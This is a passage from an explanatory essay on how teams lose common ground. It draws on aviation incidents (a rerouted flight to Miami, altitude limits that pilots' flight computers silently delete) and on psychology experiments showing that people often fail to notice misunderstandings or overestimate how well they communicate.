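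The researchers note that they have only the student's word that he saw it. His answer has the same weakness as the first officer's, since a student looking at the wrong white stripe could sincerely say the same thing. Asking him to point to the artery would have been a better test.

The demonstration also had an unplanned result. After the trainee pointed to what he believed was the cystic artery, the attending surgeon expressed doubt. It emerged that the two might not agree about what they were looking at, and they decided to search further. Koschmann and colleagues find Clark's vocabulary useful for describing this exchange, but think it leaves a hard problem unsolved. It rests on the assumption that a listener can locate the object a speaker refers to, but in surgery a beginner may look straight at an artery and be unable to recognise it.

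*The Trouble with Common Ground* (Koschmann, 2016), a commentary on a study of two programmers working together, criticizes Clark's model more broadly. It argues that the model does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person during an interaction, and it questions the model's usefulness for studying mutual awareness at work. Koschmann suggests starting instead from the sociologist Alfred Schütz's account of how people coordinate their motives.

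Nova and colleagues reply that critics have read Clark's theory too much as an account of what is in people's heads. They instead take Clark to mean that common ground is a process of building and maintaining mutual understanding, and that much of what people use in that process is observable, including explicit agreements and visible features of the setting. They support this with a field study in which ten groups of three students searched a campus for a virtual object, using tablets that displayed a shared map. Afterwards the researchers replayed each group's movements and messages, asked one player what a partner had been doing at a given moment, and then asked the partner whether that was right.

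This method tests the kind of belief that matters in the breakdown, and the crew's debriefing worked similarly. It partly answers the objection that nobody can observe common ground even indirectly. An investigator can sometimes also check the partners' accounts against what they did. The captain's actions fit the belief attributed to him, since the crew kept treating the gauge as the likely fault after he heard "No".

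But observable evidence does not settle how people understood it. Everyone could hear the captain's question on the tape, and the crew still disagreed about what he had asked. Koschmann's later criticism also applies to the first officer's explanation. The first officer may have had a definite idea of what "trouble" meant when he answered, or he may have said "No" with hardly a thought and worked out what he had meant only when he heard himself on the tape. Neither the recording nor his testimony can rule out the second possibility. In either case, the captain drew a conclusion about the wing from an answer that the first officer had not meant as information about it.

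## The flight from Dallas to Miami: three parties and a reopened decision

On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, the three people who had to coordinate worked in three different places, unlike the captain and first officer in the fuel leak simulation, who could hear each other. The person who best understood the danger missed the most important conversation. Klein and colleagues present the flight as another example of fundamental common ground breakdown. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) gives a fuller account.

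One of the three was the airline's dispatcher, who works on the ground. According to *The Aircraft Dispatcher*, a slide presentation about the job, a dispatcher is licensed, shares responsibility for a flight's safety with the captain, monitors the flight throughout, and can delay, divert or cancel it. Air traffic controllers work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the airline. Each manages one sector of airspace and hands aircraft over to the controller of the next sector.

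### What happened

The aircraft, a Boeing 727, was crossing the Florida panhandle when the dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms stretching from Tampa Bay to Miami. The filed route ran along Florida's west coast, and he thought the storms could endanger the flight. He briefed the captain and recommended turning east to Ormond Beach and then flying down the east coast to reach Miami ahead of the weather. The captain agreed and got approval from the Jacksonville control centre. The aircraft turned east, and the dispatcher moved on to the 30 or so other flights he was handling.

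When the aircraft reached the next sector, the controller told the captain that traffic along the east coast was too heavy and that the flight would have to return to its original route. The captain accepted, and the aircraft turned south-west. Other traffic forced it to slow to 180 knots, which increased its fuel consumption. Just as it was preparing to turn towards Miami, the storms crossed the airport and shut it down. The crew began to circle without knowing when they could land.

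The captain only then told the dispatcher that the controller had refused the reroute. By this time storms had either closed the other airports the flight could use or cut it off from them, and the aircraft was not authorised to land at Key West. Running low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms as it passed south of Miami. They met very heavy turbulence but landed without serious injuries.

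The table combines the two accounts.

| Moment | Dispatcher | Captain | Receiving controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher proposes the east coast route | Knows where the storms are and how they will probably move | Learns about the storms and agrees to the change | Not yet involved |
| Jacksonville approves it | Believes the problem is solved | Believes the new route is settled | Not yet involved |
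| The next sector refuses it | Does not know about the refusal | Knows about the storms and assumes that the controller does too | Knows the east coast is busy, lacks full data on the storms, and assumes the captain sees the situation the same way |
| The aircraft flies down the west coast | Assumes it is on the east coast | Has not told the dispatcher about the change | Has no further part in either account |
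| Miami closes | Learns from the captain what happened | Finds that the storms have cut off the usable airports | Has no further part in either account |

On Klein and colleagues' reading, the captain is A in the four-step script, the receiving controller is B, and the missing knowledge is why the flight had left its filed route, which the controller did not know and did not ask about. The captain thought the controller had detailed weather information, and so could take the instruction to go back as a sign that the west coast was safe enough. The captain's ready agreement may have reassured the controller in the same way. According to Smith and colleagues, however, only the dispatcher and the FAA's traffic managers, who plan the flow of traffic across whole regions, had the relevant data on how the storms were moving, so the captain and controller had settled the route without it.

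### What a third party adds

Adding a person to a joint activity increases the number of beliefs that can be wrong. If each person has one belief about what each of the others knows, two people have two such beliefs and three people have six. Each of the three also has beliefs about what the other two have told each other. The captain had not explained the storms to the receiving controller, but might have supposed that someone else had, since Jacksonville had already approved the reroute. Controllers can know different things, though it is easy to think of air traffic control as a single partner. Here one controller had approved the route and another refused it, and neither account mentions anyone passing on the reason for it.

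The dispatcher made a different kind of mistake. He had good reason to think the matter was closed, because the captain had agreed, a controller had approved, and the aircraft had turned. His belief was true until two other people changed the plan in a conversation he did not hear. Smith and colleagues describe him as "operating open loop", an engineering term for acting without feedback on the results.

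He might still have noticed the change, since dispatchers are supposed to monitor flights. But Smith and colleagues explain that dispatchers with that many flights tend to watch for new developments instead of constantly following each aircraft. The storms were moving as he had predicted, so nothing on the weather map gave him a reason to look at this flight again.

The dispatcher was like a driver in a convoy whose partner has turned off without signalling. The captain was still taking part in the joint work of getting the flight to Miami, but had abandoned the plan they had agreed on while the dispatcher still relied on it.

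The flight also shows a limit to the remedy that Klein and colleagues recommend after the Vienna incident, which is to state the purpose behind a request. The dispatcher told the captain about the storms when he proposed the new route. But the controller needed that explanation too, and the captain didn't pass it on. The dispatcher never spoke to the controller. If he had known that the controller was reopening the decision, he could have given the explanation himself.

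### The questions nobody asked

The controller could have asked why the flight was on the east coast route. But heavy traffic was reason enough to refuse that route whatever the answer, and airlines often asked for routes that merely suited them better. Smith and colleagues report that one airline made 15,279 requests in a year for routes other than the FAA's preferred ones, and that the FAA approved 75% of them. Those requests came before take-off, and the airline reported saving fuel, but they suggest that it was ordinary to turn an airline down. Unless someone mentioned the storms, a controller could easily assume that a reroute for safety was meant to save money.

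The captain could have asked the controller, "Do you know we came this way to avoid the storms?" Someone who assumes the controller has a complete picture of the weather has no reason to ask. The question might even have sounded like an attempt to argue with the refusal.

A call to the dispatcher would have been more useful, because even a controller who knew about the storms would have had too much traffic on the east coast. The dispatcher knew how the weather was developing and could have helped the captain look for another plan while more airports were still within reach. Smith and colleagues note that the rules also required the crew to notify the dispatcher if they were considering a "significant" deviation from the flight plan. But the captain would have needed the dispatcher's view of the weather to see how significant this change was. Formally, the aircraft was also returning to its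 flight plan, along a route the dispatcher had originally filed.

Finally, the dispatcher could have called the captain to ask whether the reroute was still in place, but he had no more reason to call about this flight than about any of his others.

Smith and colleagues consider two technical remedies. Airlines could give crews a wider view of the weather. The captain would then probably have looked at the weather in southern Florida before accepting the change. But crews with better displays might consult their dispatchers less, which would weaken the protection of having two people consider each flight. The alternative is software that alerts the dispatcher whenever a flight's route changes significantly.

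An alert would have directly addressed the dispatcher's mistake, but it brings back the problem of interpreting silence. A dispatcher who relies on the software will take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing important has changed, which is a sound inference only if the designers anticipated every kind of important change. Smith and colleagues worry especially about dangers that come from something a crew has failed to do, because omissions are harder for software to detect. They say the case offers designers "cautions" rather than answers, and they suggest using several complementary safeguards.

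### Six causes of lost common ground

Both the fuel leak and the Miami flight come from *Cognitive Wavelength* (2000), a report by Gary Klein, David Woods and three others for the United States Air Force Research Laboratory. It is about how people who work apart revise a plan together. Klein and colleagues draw on that research to list six reasons why teams lose common ground.

| Cause | Was it present on the Miami flight? |
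|---|---|
| The team members lack experience of working together | Unknown. Neither account says whether the captain and the controllers had dealt with one another before. |
| They have access to different data | Yes. The dispatcher had the weather picture, and the controller had the traffic. |
| They have no clear rationale for a leader's directives | In part. The captain heard a reason for each change of route, but the receiving controller apparently never heard the reason for the reroute. |
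| They do not know about differences in stance, such as workload and competing priorities | Probably. The controller was concentrating on north–south traffic along the east coast, and the dispatcher was busy with other flights. |
| They unexpectedly lose communications, or lack the skill to repair the loss | No sign of it. The captain reached the dispatcher once he had a reason to call. |
| They fail to monitor whether messages have got through, and become confused about who knows what | Yes. This cause is the breakdown itself. |

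The causes worked together. The captain and the controller saw the situation differently because they had different data and different priorities, and confusion about who knew what stopped them from noticing. Pilots, dispatchers and controllers have different information on every flight, because no one person could handle all of it, so different data alone does little to explain why this flight went wrong.

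Klein and colleagues say that in the incidents the researchers studied, common ground continually eroded and people continually repaired it, which they regard as the normal condition of a team. But they present the list without saying how many incidents the researchers examined, how they chose them, or how often each cause appeared. The list is therefore useful as a checklist, but it gives no basis for ranking the causes or estimating how common the breakdown is.

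### What a reconstructed incident can show

Even for this flight, there is little evidence of what people believed. Only Klein and colleagues say that the captain assumed the controller knew about the weather. Smith and colleagues call the case a striking illustration of two kinds of error, but do not say which one the captain made. The first is a false assumption about what someone else has already considered, and the second is a misjudgement about whether a change is important enough to discuss. The accounts also differ on smaller points. In one, the dispatcher obtained the first approval and another centre refused the route, while in the other, the captain obtained it and another sector refused.

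The flight is a good example of the pattern only if the captain believed that the controller had considered the storms. The captain may have believed this, but may instead have accepted the change in the hope of reaching Miami before the storms did, or because a controller who says the airspace is full seems to leave little choice. In either of those cases, the captain could have known that the controller was not thinking about the weather. The flight would still have gone badly and the dispatcher would still have been uninformed, but the captain would have had no false belief about what the controller knew. A recording of the radio conversation and an early interview with the captain might settle the matter, but neither account quotes such evidence. The fit with the script is therefore plausible but less secure than in the Vienna lecture, where Gary could report his own assumption.

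Knowing the outcome makes the captain's decision look worse than it may have looked at the time. The storms closed Miami as the aircraft was about to turn towards it. If the aircraft had not slowed down for traffic, it might have landed before the closure. The captain would then have made the same assumption about the controller, but probably nobody would have written about the flight.

Studying only incidents also creates a selection problem, because it leaves out the flights that ended safely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers refuse 1,000 reroutes and ten of those flights end in serious trouble. In five of the ten, the captain wrongly believed that the controller knew the reason for the reroute. If captains held that false belief on 100 of the 1,000 flights, the risk of trouble was 5% on those flights and about 0.6% on the rest. If they held it on 500, the risk was 1% with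 or without it. An investigator who read only the ten incident reports could not tell which was the case.

Successful repairs are mostly missing from such records too. A captain who says "we came this way because of the storms" and gets a better route in reply has no reason to file a report. Investigators who never hear of these exchanges may conclude that people handle reroutes badly, when they usually handle them well. They also can't learn what prompted the captain to speak.

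These objections count heavily against using incidents to measure how often breakdowns happen or how much harm they do, but much less against using them to learn how a breakdown can happen. A single flight is enough to show that a rule about reporting significant changes can fail when the person applying it cannot see what makes a change significant. The account of the dispatcher's part is also less open to these objections, because it depends on who spoke to whom and when, with little guesswork about anyone's thoughts.

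Researchers can then look for the same mechanism by other methods. For *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* (1996), Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote reports of invented incidents set in possible future air traffic systems. They presented these as if they were real to groups of controllers, dispatchers and pilots, and asked how people could have avoided the incidents. In another exercise, participants acted out a developing situation by moving aircraft around a gaming board. Forty practitioners took part across all the studies. With these methods, researchers do not have to wait for an accident, and they can bring together people who normally see only their own part of a flight. But the researchers choose what goes wrong in an invented incident, and the professionals discussing it already know to look for a misunderstanding.

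Experiments can come closer to the conditions of the Miami flight. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Shared Information* (Farley, 1999) examined how pilots and controllers negotiate reroutes when they share information. *Problem Solving in a Distributed Collaborative Environment* (Obradovich and Smith) studied eight pairs of people from two organisations with different expertise as they worked on inefficiencies in air traffic management. When researchers decide in advance what each person will know, they don't have to reconstruct it afterwards, and they can record the misunderstandings that people catch as well as those they miss.

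## Crossed conversations: experiments on noticing misunderstanding

Researchers who create a misunderstanding know exactly when it began and can ask every participant afterwards whether they noticed it. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) secretly crossed pairs of text conversations, so that people received messages meant for someone else. More than a third of them failed to notice.

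### How the researchers crossed the conversations

Each session involved four students in two pairs. The members of a pair met for the first time that day and did not know that the other pair existed. They sat in separate rooms, each at a computer that displayed a cartoon of five famous people beside a chat window. The other pair's cartoon showed five different people against a very different background. The session had four stages.

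1. Both pairs chatted for 15 minutes. In the first study, partners had the same cartoon in different colours and had to find the differences. In the second, they discussed which of the five people they would most and least like to spend a day with.
2. Four times, the software connected each student to a random member of the other pair for 30 seconds. Nothing on the screen marked the change, and every incoming message still carried the label "Partner".
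3. Afterwards, the students answered questions about whether the conversation had gone smoothly, whether they had had trouble communicating and whether they had noticed anything unusual.
4. Finally, they read that half of all participants had received some messages meant for another person. They said which group they thought they were in, and a correct answer earned them $3.

In fact, the software had crossed the conversations of all 40 students, 20 in each study. Galantucci and Roberts also described such a switch to 20 other students and professors, and all 20 expected people to notice it.

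One transcript shows how a conversation could continue despite a crossing. A student discussing a flower next to Mother Teresa received the stray message "she looks like a singer", which someone in the other pair had written about a blonde woman in the other cartoon. The student tried to repair the misunderstanding by asking who looked like a singer. By then the crossing had ended, so the question went to the student's real partner, who had never mentioned a singer. The partner still gave a plausible answer, suggesting Cleopatra because she seemed to be holding a makeshift microphone.

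### How many people noticed

Galantucci and Roberts left out six students whose final answer contradicted everything they had said earlier. Of the other 34, 21 said they were in the crossed group and 13 (38%) said they were not. Some of the 13 might have received no obviously odd messages, so the researchers searched the transcripts for sudden references to people who were not in the cartoon. They also asked four judges to sort crossed transcripts from normal ones, and the judges got 35 of the 40 crossed ones right. Without the doubtful cases, 8 of 26 students (31%) had missed the crossings.

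Some of the students who answered correctly were probably guessing. In a comparison group of 20 who chatted without any crossings, six (30%) still said that they were in the crossed group. Among all 40 students with crossed conversations, including the six inconsistent ones, 26 (65%) said so. If 30% of those who noticed nothing guessed "crossed", then the share *d* who really noticed satisfies

*d* + 0.30 × (1 − *d*) = 0.65,

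which gives *d* = 0.50. On this rough estimate, half of them missed the crossings.

Galantucci and Roberts emphasise that the detection rate did not differ significantly from chance, which they define as 50%. With only 34 people, this is weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 78%. The comparison group is a better baseline, and the difference between 65% and 30% suggests that many students did notice something.

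The experiment fits the four-step script better than it may seem to. A student who sends a message during a crossing believes her partner has read it. Her partner hasn't, and doesn't ask about it because he or she doesn't know it was sent. Paul and Don, the teammates with the faulty mailing list, were in the same position for longer. But the students received replies from a stranger, whereas in the script there is no reply. The final question was also about odd messages they had received, not about messages of their own that had failed to reach their partners.

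### Planted messages and a nonsense sentence

Crossings vary in how disruptive they are, because a stray message may happen to fit. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, therefore replaced one message from each partner with a fake. Eighty students discussed photographs of six famous people. Half received a message that called someone not pictured, such as Oprah, an icon "of these six". The other half received one that contradicted their partner's gender, so a man might seem to call Marilyn an icon for "women like me". The partners had sat opposite each other before the chat, so they knew whom they were talking to.

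The researchers excluded 12 unreliable answers. Of the remaining 68 students, 26 (38%) had missed the fake, although the evidence had been on their screens. The researchers then told everyone there had been a fake and asked them to find it in the transcript. Of the 26 who had missed it, 12 could now place it to within three lines.

People did worse in person. *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports this version, and a journal article, *Content deafness* (2018), followed. Thirty students each spent about 15 minutes ranking silly questions, such as whether they would rather live in a tree or a cave, with someone who was secretly working for the experimenters. While the student was silent, this person said clearly, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." An experimenter ended the conversation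 a minute later. Twenty students said they had heard no nonsensical sentence, and on average rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10.

| Experiment | What was wrong | Students counted | Failed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat about colour differences | Messages from another conversation | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| Text chat about famous people | Messages from another conversation | 15 | 5 (33%) |
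| Text chat about photographs | A person who was not in the photographs | 35 | 15 (43%) |
| Text chat about photographs | A message that contradicted the partner's gender | 33 | 11 (33%) |
| Conversation in person | A nonsense sentence | 30 | 20 (67%) |

Forgetting may partly explain the last result. Of the ten students who said they had heard a nonsensical sentence, only one could pick it out of a list a few minutes later, so some of the other 20 may have noticed it and forgotten. The students in the text chats could still see earlier messages on the screen.

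All five experiments come from the same research group, and a study from outside it gives a more favourable picture. Micklos and Walker (2020), in *Are people sensitive to problems in communication?*, had 44 pairs describe abstract shapes to each other by text chat over 72 trials, with accuracy as the goal. The partner identifying the shape was less confident on the trials that failed. Pairs also failed more often on trials where someone asked for clarification, which suggests that people asked when there was real trouble. This is evidence of some sensitivity to misunderstanding, though a partner who is less confident on a failed trial can still be too confident to ask for clarification.

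### Speakers who think they have made themselves clear

The crossed conversations test whether people notice that something has gone wrong. Other experiments measure how well people think they are communicating, which matters because A's mistake in the script starts with a belief about what B knows.

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey a particular meaning. According to an article in the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, 40 pairs took part. Each speaker had 16 sentences and knew they were ambiguous. After each one, the speaker turned away so as not to see the listener's face, and judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought listeners had understood 72% of the sentences, but the actual figure was 61%.

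The newspaper adds that speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong 46% of the time. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a university news article, interprets the figure in the same way, and reports that speakers wrongly thought they had failed in only 12% of cases. These numbers do not add up on that reading. They do if speakers thought they had succeeded with 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and had failed with 12% of those that listeners understood:

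0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61% ≈ 72%.

In that case, listeners misunderstood about a quarter of the sentences that speakers thought they had conveyed. When a listener misunderstood, the speaker failed to notice nearly half the time.

Keysar and Henly then played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people and told them the intended meanings. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the sentences, slightly below the true figure. They did not overestimate listeners' understanding, even though they knew the intended meanings as well as the speakers did.

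Written messages carry no intonation, and people underestimate how much this matters. In five experiments, Kruger and colleagues (*Egocentrism over e-mail*, 2005) found that people overestimated how well they could communicate by email. A writer who intends sarcasm "hears" it in the sentence and expects the reader to hear it too. Readers also overestimated how well they had understood.

A larger, preregistered study, *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), measured speakers' and listeners' errors together. In 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, one person said 12 phrases, each with four possible meanings, while the other listened with their back turned. The researchers paid both people for success. They also played recordings of the phrases to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese and had English versions of the phrases and meanings in front of them.

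| Experiment | Actually understood | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' estimate | Informed overhearers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar and Henly | 61% | 72% | not available | 56% |
| *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, shared language | 44% | 70% | 85% | not tested |
| *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, no shared language | 35% | 50% | 65% | not tested |

The study replicated the speakers' overconfidence in another language and found that listeners were even more overconfident. For 61% of the phrases spoken in pairs who shared a language, both people thought the listener had understood. They were both wrong in 48% of those cases, or about 29% of these pairs' phrases, and in a real conversation neither would have had a reason to ask a question. Confidence was also a weak guide to accuracy, with an average correlation of only 0.23 for speakers and 0.17 for listeners.

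### Friends, spouses and similar languages

Klein and colleagues list inexperience in working together as one cause of lost common ground, but familiarity may make the loss harder to notice. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested 24 couples who had been married for 14 years on average. Two couples at a time sat in a circle, facing outwards, and took turns saying ambiguous phrases. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. Speakers expected their spouses to understand many more phrases than the two strangers would, but the spouses did no better. In a similar experiment with students, speakers again expected their friends to do much better than strangers, but the friends did at most slightly better.

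Another of their experiments suggests how this happens. A student moved objects around a grid on instructions from a partner who could not see into every slot. When the partner asked for "the mouse", they meant a computer mouse that both could see, but the student could also see a toy mouse in a slot hidden from the partner. Students glanced at the toy about equally often whether the partner was a friend or a stranger (63% and 65% of the time). But they were slower to correct themselves with a friend, and grabbed the wrong object in 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues conclude that people actively track a stranger's viewpoint because they know they must, and relax with a friend.

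The evidence on closeness is mixed, since Kruger and colleagues' third experiment did not find this pattern. Savitsky and colleagues also note that friends may feel freer to ask questions, and that partners who share a narrow field, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may actually communicate better within it. They expect trouble when people carry their confidence into a less familiar field. Gary and Dave were in this position, as close colleagues dealing with a talk only one of them had given.

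*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found a similar effect between languages. Italians overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than to Northern Jiangsu Chinese, while Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Hearing a language closer to their own made listeners more confident, which accounted for at least part of the larger error.

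### Why people fail to notice

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for these errors, and the experiments help to separate them.

The first explanation is that people judge from their own viewpoint. Someone who knows what a sentence means finds it hard to imagine hearing it without that knowledge. This predicts that everyone who knows the intended meaning will overestimate how clear the sentence is, and that listeners, who do not know it, will not. Both predictions fail in their simple form. Keysar and Henly's overhearers knew the meaning and did not overestimate, while the Mandarin-speaking listeners did not know it and overestimated by 41 percentage points, compared with 26 for the speakers.

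A narrower version of this explanation has more support. Speakers know which pauses and stresses they used to make the meaning clear, and may overestimate how much these help listeners. Schonwlad reports that speakers were more overconfident about sentences like "Angela shot the man with the gun", where intonation might help, than about sentences with an ambiguous word such as "letter", where it cannot. But even this version explains little about the planted messages, because a student who judged the Oprah message from his own viewpoint should have seen at once that Oprah was not in his photographs.

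The second explanation is charity. People assume that a partner's remark is relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it so, as the partner who nominated Cleopatra did. Listeners seem to be more charitable to some speakers than to others. *People leniently interpret sentences from second-language accented and language disordered speakers* (Chen, Chau and Schroeder, 2026) replicated an earlier finding that people interpret sentences leniently when the speaker has a foreign accent, and extended it to speakers with language disorders. If charity were the whole explanation, people should miss mainly the oddities they can explain. But students most often missed the nonsense sentence, which had no sensible interpretation. Some may have dismissed it as a joke, which would be a form of charity.

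The third explanation is that checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. A check is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a misunderstanding, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of checking, including the awkwardness of interrupting. In a chat with a stranger about Cleopatra, *L* is close to zero. This explanation predicts that people will notice more when accuracy matters and less when questions are socially costly. The results of Micklos and Walker fit the first prediction. The poor results in person fit the second, and Roberts and colleagues think that the pressure to keep a conversation pleasant helps to explain them.

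People might avoid the burden of checking in two ways. They might notice an oddity and let it pass, which *Behavioral dynamics of conversation, (mis)communication and coordination in noisy environments* describes as a well-documented habit. Or they might save effort earlier, by not monitoring closely enough to notice. The $3 reward helps to distinguish these, because it gave students who had noticed something and kept quiet out of politeness a good reason to say so at the end. Politeness alone therefore cannot account for the failures unless people also forgot what they had noticed.

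Effort does not explain the overconfidence, because the Mandarin-speaking pairs had money at stake and their listeners could not ask questions anyway. But overconfidence makes people check too little. The speakers in those pairs estimated *p* at about 30% when it was 56%. A partner with such a low estimate will skip worthwhile checks even if he is willing to make the effort.

The third explanation therefore fits the crossed conversations best, but some form of the first is still needed to explain speakers' confidence. The comparison is indirect because the experiments differ in task, medium and kind of oddity. A more decisive test would cross every pair's conversation in the same way and vary only how much each pair stood to lose.

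### From student chats to trained crews

Most of these participants were students with little at stake, and the students in the crossed conversations were strangers. A flight crew has practised procedures and a strong reason to get things right, so the failure rates in the table do not apply to cockpits. Galantucci and Roberts note that pilots and controllers follow strict protocols when landing a plane. They take the need for such protocols as a sign that accurate communication requires great effort and does not come naturally.

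The experiments with ambiguous phrases have a different limit, because they allowed no feedback. The findings of *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* therefore apply most directly to one-way messages such as emails, voicemails and lectures, and more tentatively to conversation. However, the researchers had told participants that every phrase was ambiguous, a warning people seldom get in ordinary life.

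Feedback can also go wrong. The same article tells of Mr Y. Bassok, who was booking a ticket by telephone. When the travel agent asked for his first initial, he said "Y", and she explained that she needed it for the reservation. He realised that she had heard "why", told her that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. She took the final O and K as "OK", said OK herself and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

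Training and high stakes do not remove the problem either. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* describes a field study by Chang and colleagues (2010) of hospital interns handing over patients at a change of shift. For 60% of the patients, the departing and incoming interns differed on which information was most important. Some of these differences may have been disagreements between interns who understood each other, so the figure is not a direct count of misunderstandings. But the interns were unaware of the differences and rated the handovers highly.

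## The deleted altitude limits: pilots and flight computers in a simulator

In the cases so far, both partners were people, and either could have asked a question. Airline pilots also work with a flight management system, a computer that steers the aircraft along a route they have typed in. It rarely prompts them for clarification. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied experienced pilots using this kind of automation in a simulator and published the results in 2000. Klein and colleagues, who include Woods, use one scenario from the study to argue that the fundamental common ground breakdown also occurs between people and machines.

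In the scenario, a pilot is preparing to descend. Air traffic control clears him for an instrument landing on runway 24L and gives him altitude limits for several waypoints, which are fixed points along the arrival route. He enters all of this into the flight computer. Soon some equipment fails, and control moves him to the parallel runway, 24R. The altitude limits still apply. When the pilot enters the new runway, the computer accepts the change and starts to act on it, but also deletes the limits. Unless he notices and steps in, the aircraft will violate the limits as it descends.

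### What the pilot expected and what the display showed

The pilot expects the computer to keep applying the altitude limits, as a human colleague would. Two people in the cockpit would both know that the change of runway had nothing to do with the limits. But the computer follows a fixed rule that a new approach replaces both the old one and its limits.

The rule has some logic, since a different approach may have different limits and a computer that silently kept the old ones could also cause trouble. The worse fault was in the display, which showed the new runway but marked the deletion only by removing two indications.

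The new runway on the screen therefore gave the pilot positive evidence, but only that the computer had received his entry. On the joint action ladder, it was like an email that says "got it, thanks". If he took it to mean that the computer was now set up for everything control had asked of him, he made an upward inference.

According to Klein and colleagues, 4 of the 18 pilots never noticed or understood what the computer had done. The other 14 (78%) noticed at some point, but 12 of them could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. Only two pilots (11%) detected the problem in time. With so few pilots, the 11% figure is imprecise (its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 35%), but even 35% would be a poor result for experienced professionals.

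The pilots' late detection fits a wider pattern. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, summarise several years of research on what they call automation surprises, which are coordination surprises with a machine as the partner. They found that crews seldom discover a misunderstanding from the displays and usually discover it when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through a target altitude without levelling off. With a deleted altitude limit, that is too late, because the unexpected behaviour is the violation.

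Woods and Sarter find the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The deletion clearly meets the third condition, and it meets the second for any pilot who did not know the rule. It meets the first in part, because the pilot had just given an instruction, but not one to delete anything.

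### Why the missing indications were hard to see

The pilots technically had the information in front of them. Woods and Sarter distinguish the availability of data, which means only that the data exist somewhere, from observability, which depends on how much work it takes to get meaning from the data. They judge a set of displays by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. The altitude display fails this test because a pilot can notice that two indications are gone only by remembering them and having a reason to check, and a pilot who is sure the limits are still in the computer has no such reason.

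The timing of a runway change makes matters worse, because it comes just as the pilot is getting ready to descend. Woods and Sarter observe that clumsy automation demands the most attention when people have the least to spare. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it," and they doubt that telling pilots to watch the displays more closely helps much.

They would rather have displays that draw attention to changes, show what the aircraft will do next, and let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. The moving map already does much of this for horizontal navigation. They suggest pilots need a picture of the vertical path too, though they expect it to be harder to design. Deleting a limit could visibly change the line of the descent there, so the pilot would not have to notice that something was missing.

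Even a pilot who catches the problem may not find out what caused it. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), a later simulator study of automated flight decks, found that pilots completed the scenario successfully, but the design of the feedback delayed their detection of disturbances, which made the disturbances more severe. The pilots seldom tried to diagnose the cause, because they were short of time and did not know enough about the system. A pilot who levels off by hand but never learns about the deletion rule still has a false belief about the computer, and is likely to make the same mistake at the next change of runway.

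Woods and Sarter say that full simulations reveal many problems of this kind, but that they turn up only occasionally in airline service and mostly do no harm, though a small number contribute to near misses or accidents. They credit the crews for the limited harm, because crews work around awkward features or avoid using them. The simulator results therefore don't measure how often accidents happen, but automation that drops a task without a signal the crew notices can still contribute to a disaster, as it did on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

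### A partner that cannot miss anything

The case fits the four-step script if A is the pilot, B is the computer, and the missing knowledge is that the altitude limits still apply.

| Step | The flight computer | A human colleague in its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A believes that B has some knowledge. | The pilot entered the limits and believes that the computer still holds them. | The pilot would believe the same, and would usually be right. |
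| 2. B lacks it and does not know that he is supposed to have it. | The computer has deleted the limits and keeps no record that they still apply. | Someone who had forgotten the figures would probably remember that there were some. |
| 3. B therefore does not ask for it. | Nothing in the software produces a question. | The colleague could ask, "Same altitudes as before?" |
| 4. A takes the lack of a request as confirmation. | The pilot sees the new runway, gets no query and carries on. | The colleague's silence would be some evidence that he still had the limits. |

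As with the dispatcher on the Miami flight, the pilot's belief was true when he formed it, because the computer had the limits then and lost them later.

The second step changes most. Dave had not heard of the exercise handouts, but he could have known that they were missing and asked for them. The flight computer can detect that something is missing only if its designers have written a check for that particular thing. Without such a check, nobody will report the gap in its data.

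Its failure to ask is therefore no evidence at all. The computer stays silent 100% of the time whether it has the limits or not, so by Bayes' rule a pilot who was 90% sure that it had them should still be 90% sure:

(0.90 × 1) / (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.90.

All the evidence was in the display, but the pilot had to recognize that the two missing indications showed a problem, even though the lack of a warning suggested that all was well.

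Pilots are prone to this mistake because, as Klein and colleagues point out, people often predict a teammate by imagining what they would think in his place. This usually works because the teammate's mind is much like theirs, but it seldom works with a machine. A pilot who imagines that he would remember the altitude limits after a change of runway will wrongly conclude that the computer keeps them too.

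### Can a machine share common ground?

It may seem odd to say that the pilot and the computer lost common ground if the computer cannot know or believe anything. Klein and colleagues discuss a similar objection by the computer scientist William Clancey. He argued in 2004 that coordination between people and software agents is too shallow to be called "collaboration" or "teamwork", because it rests on artificial goals and lacks the richness of human activities. He thought true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project as well as a job or a task. He preferred to call a software agent an assistant.

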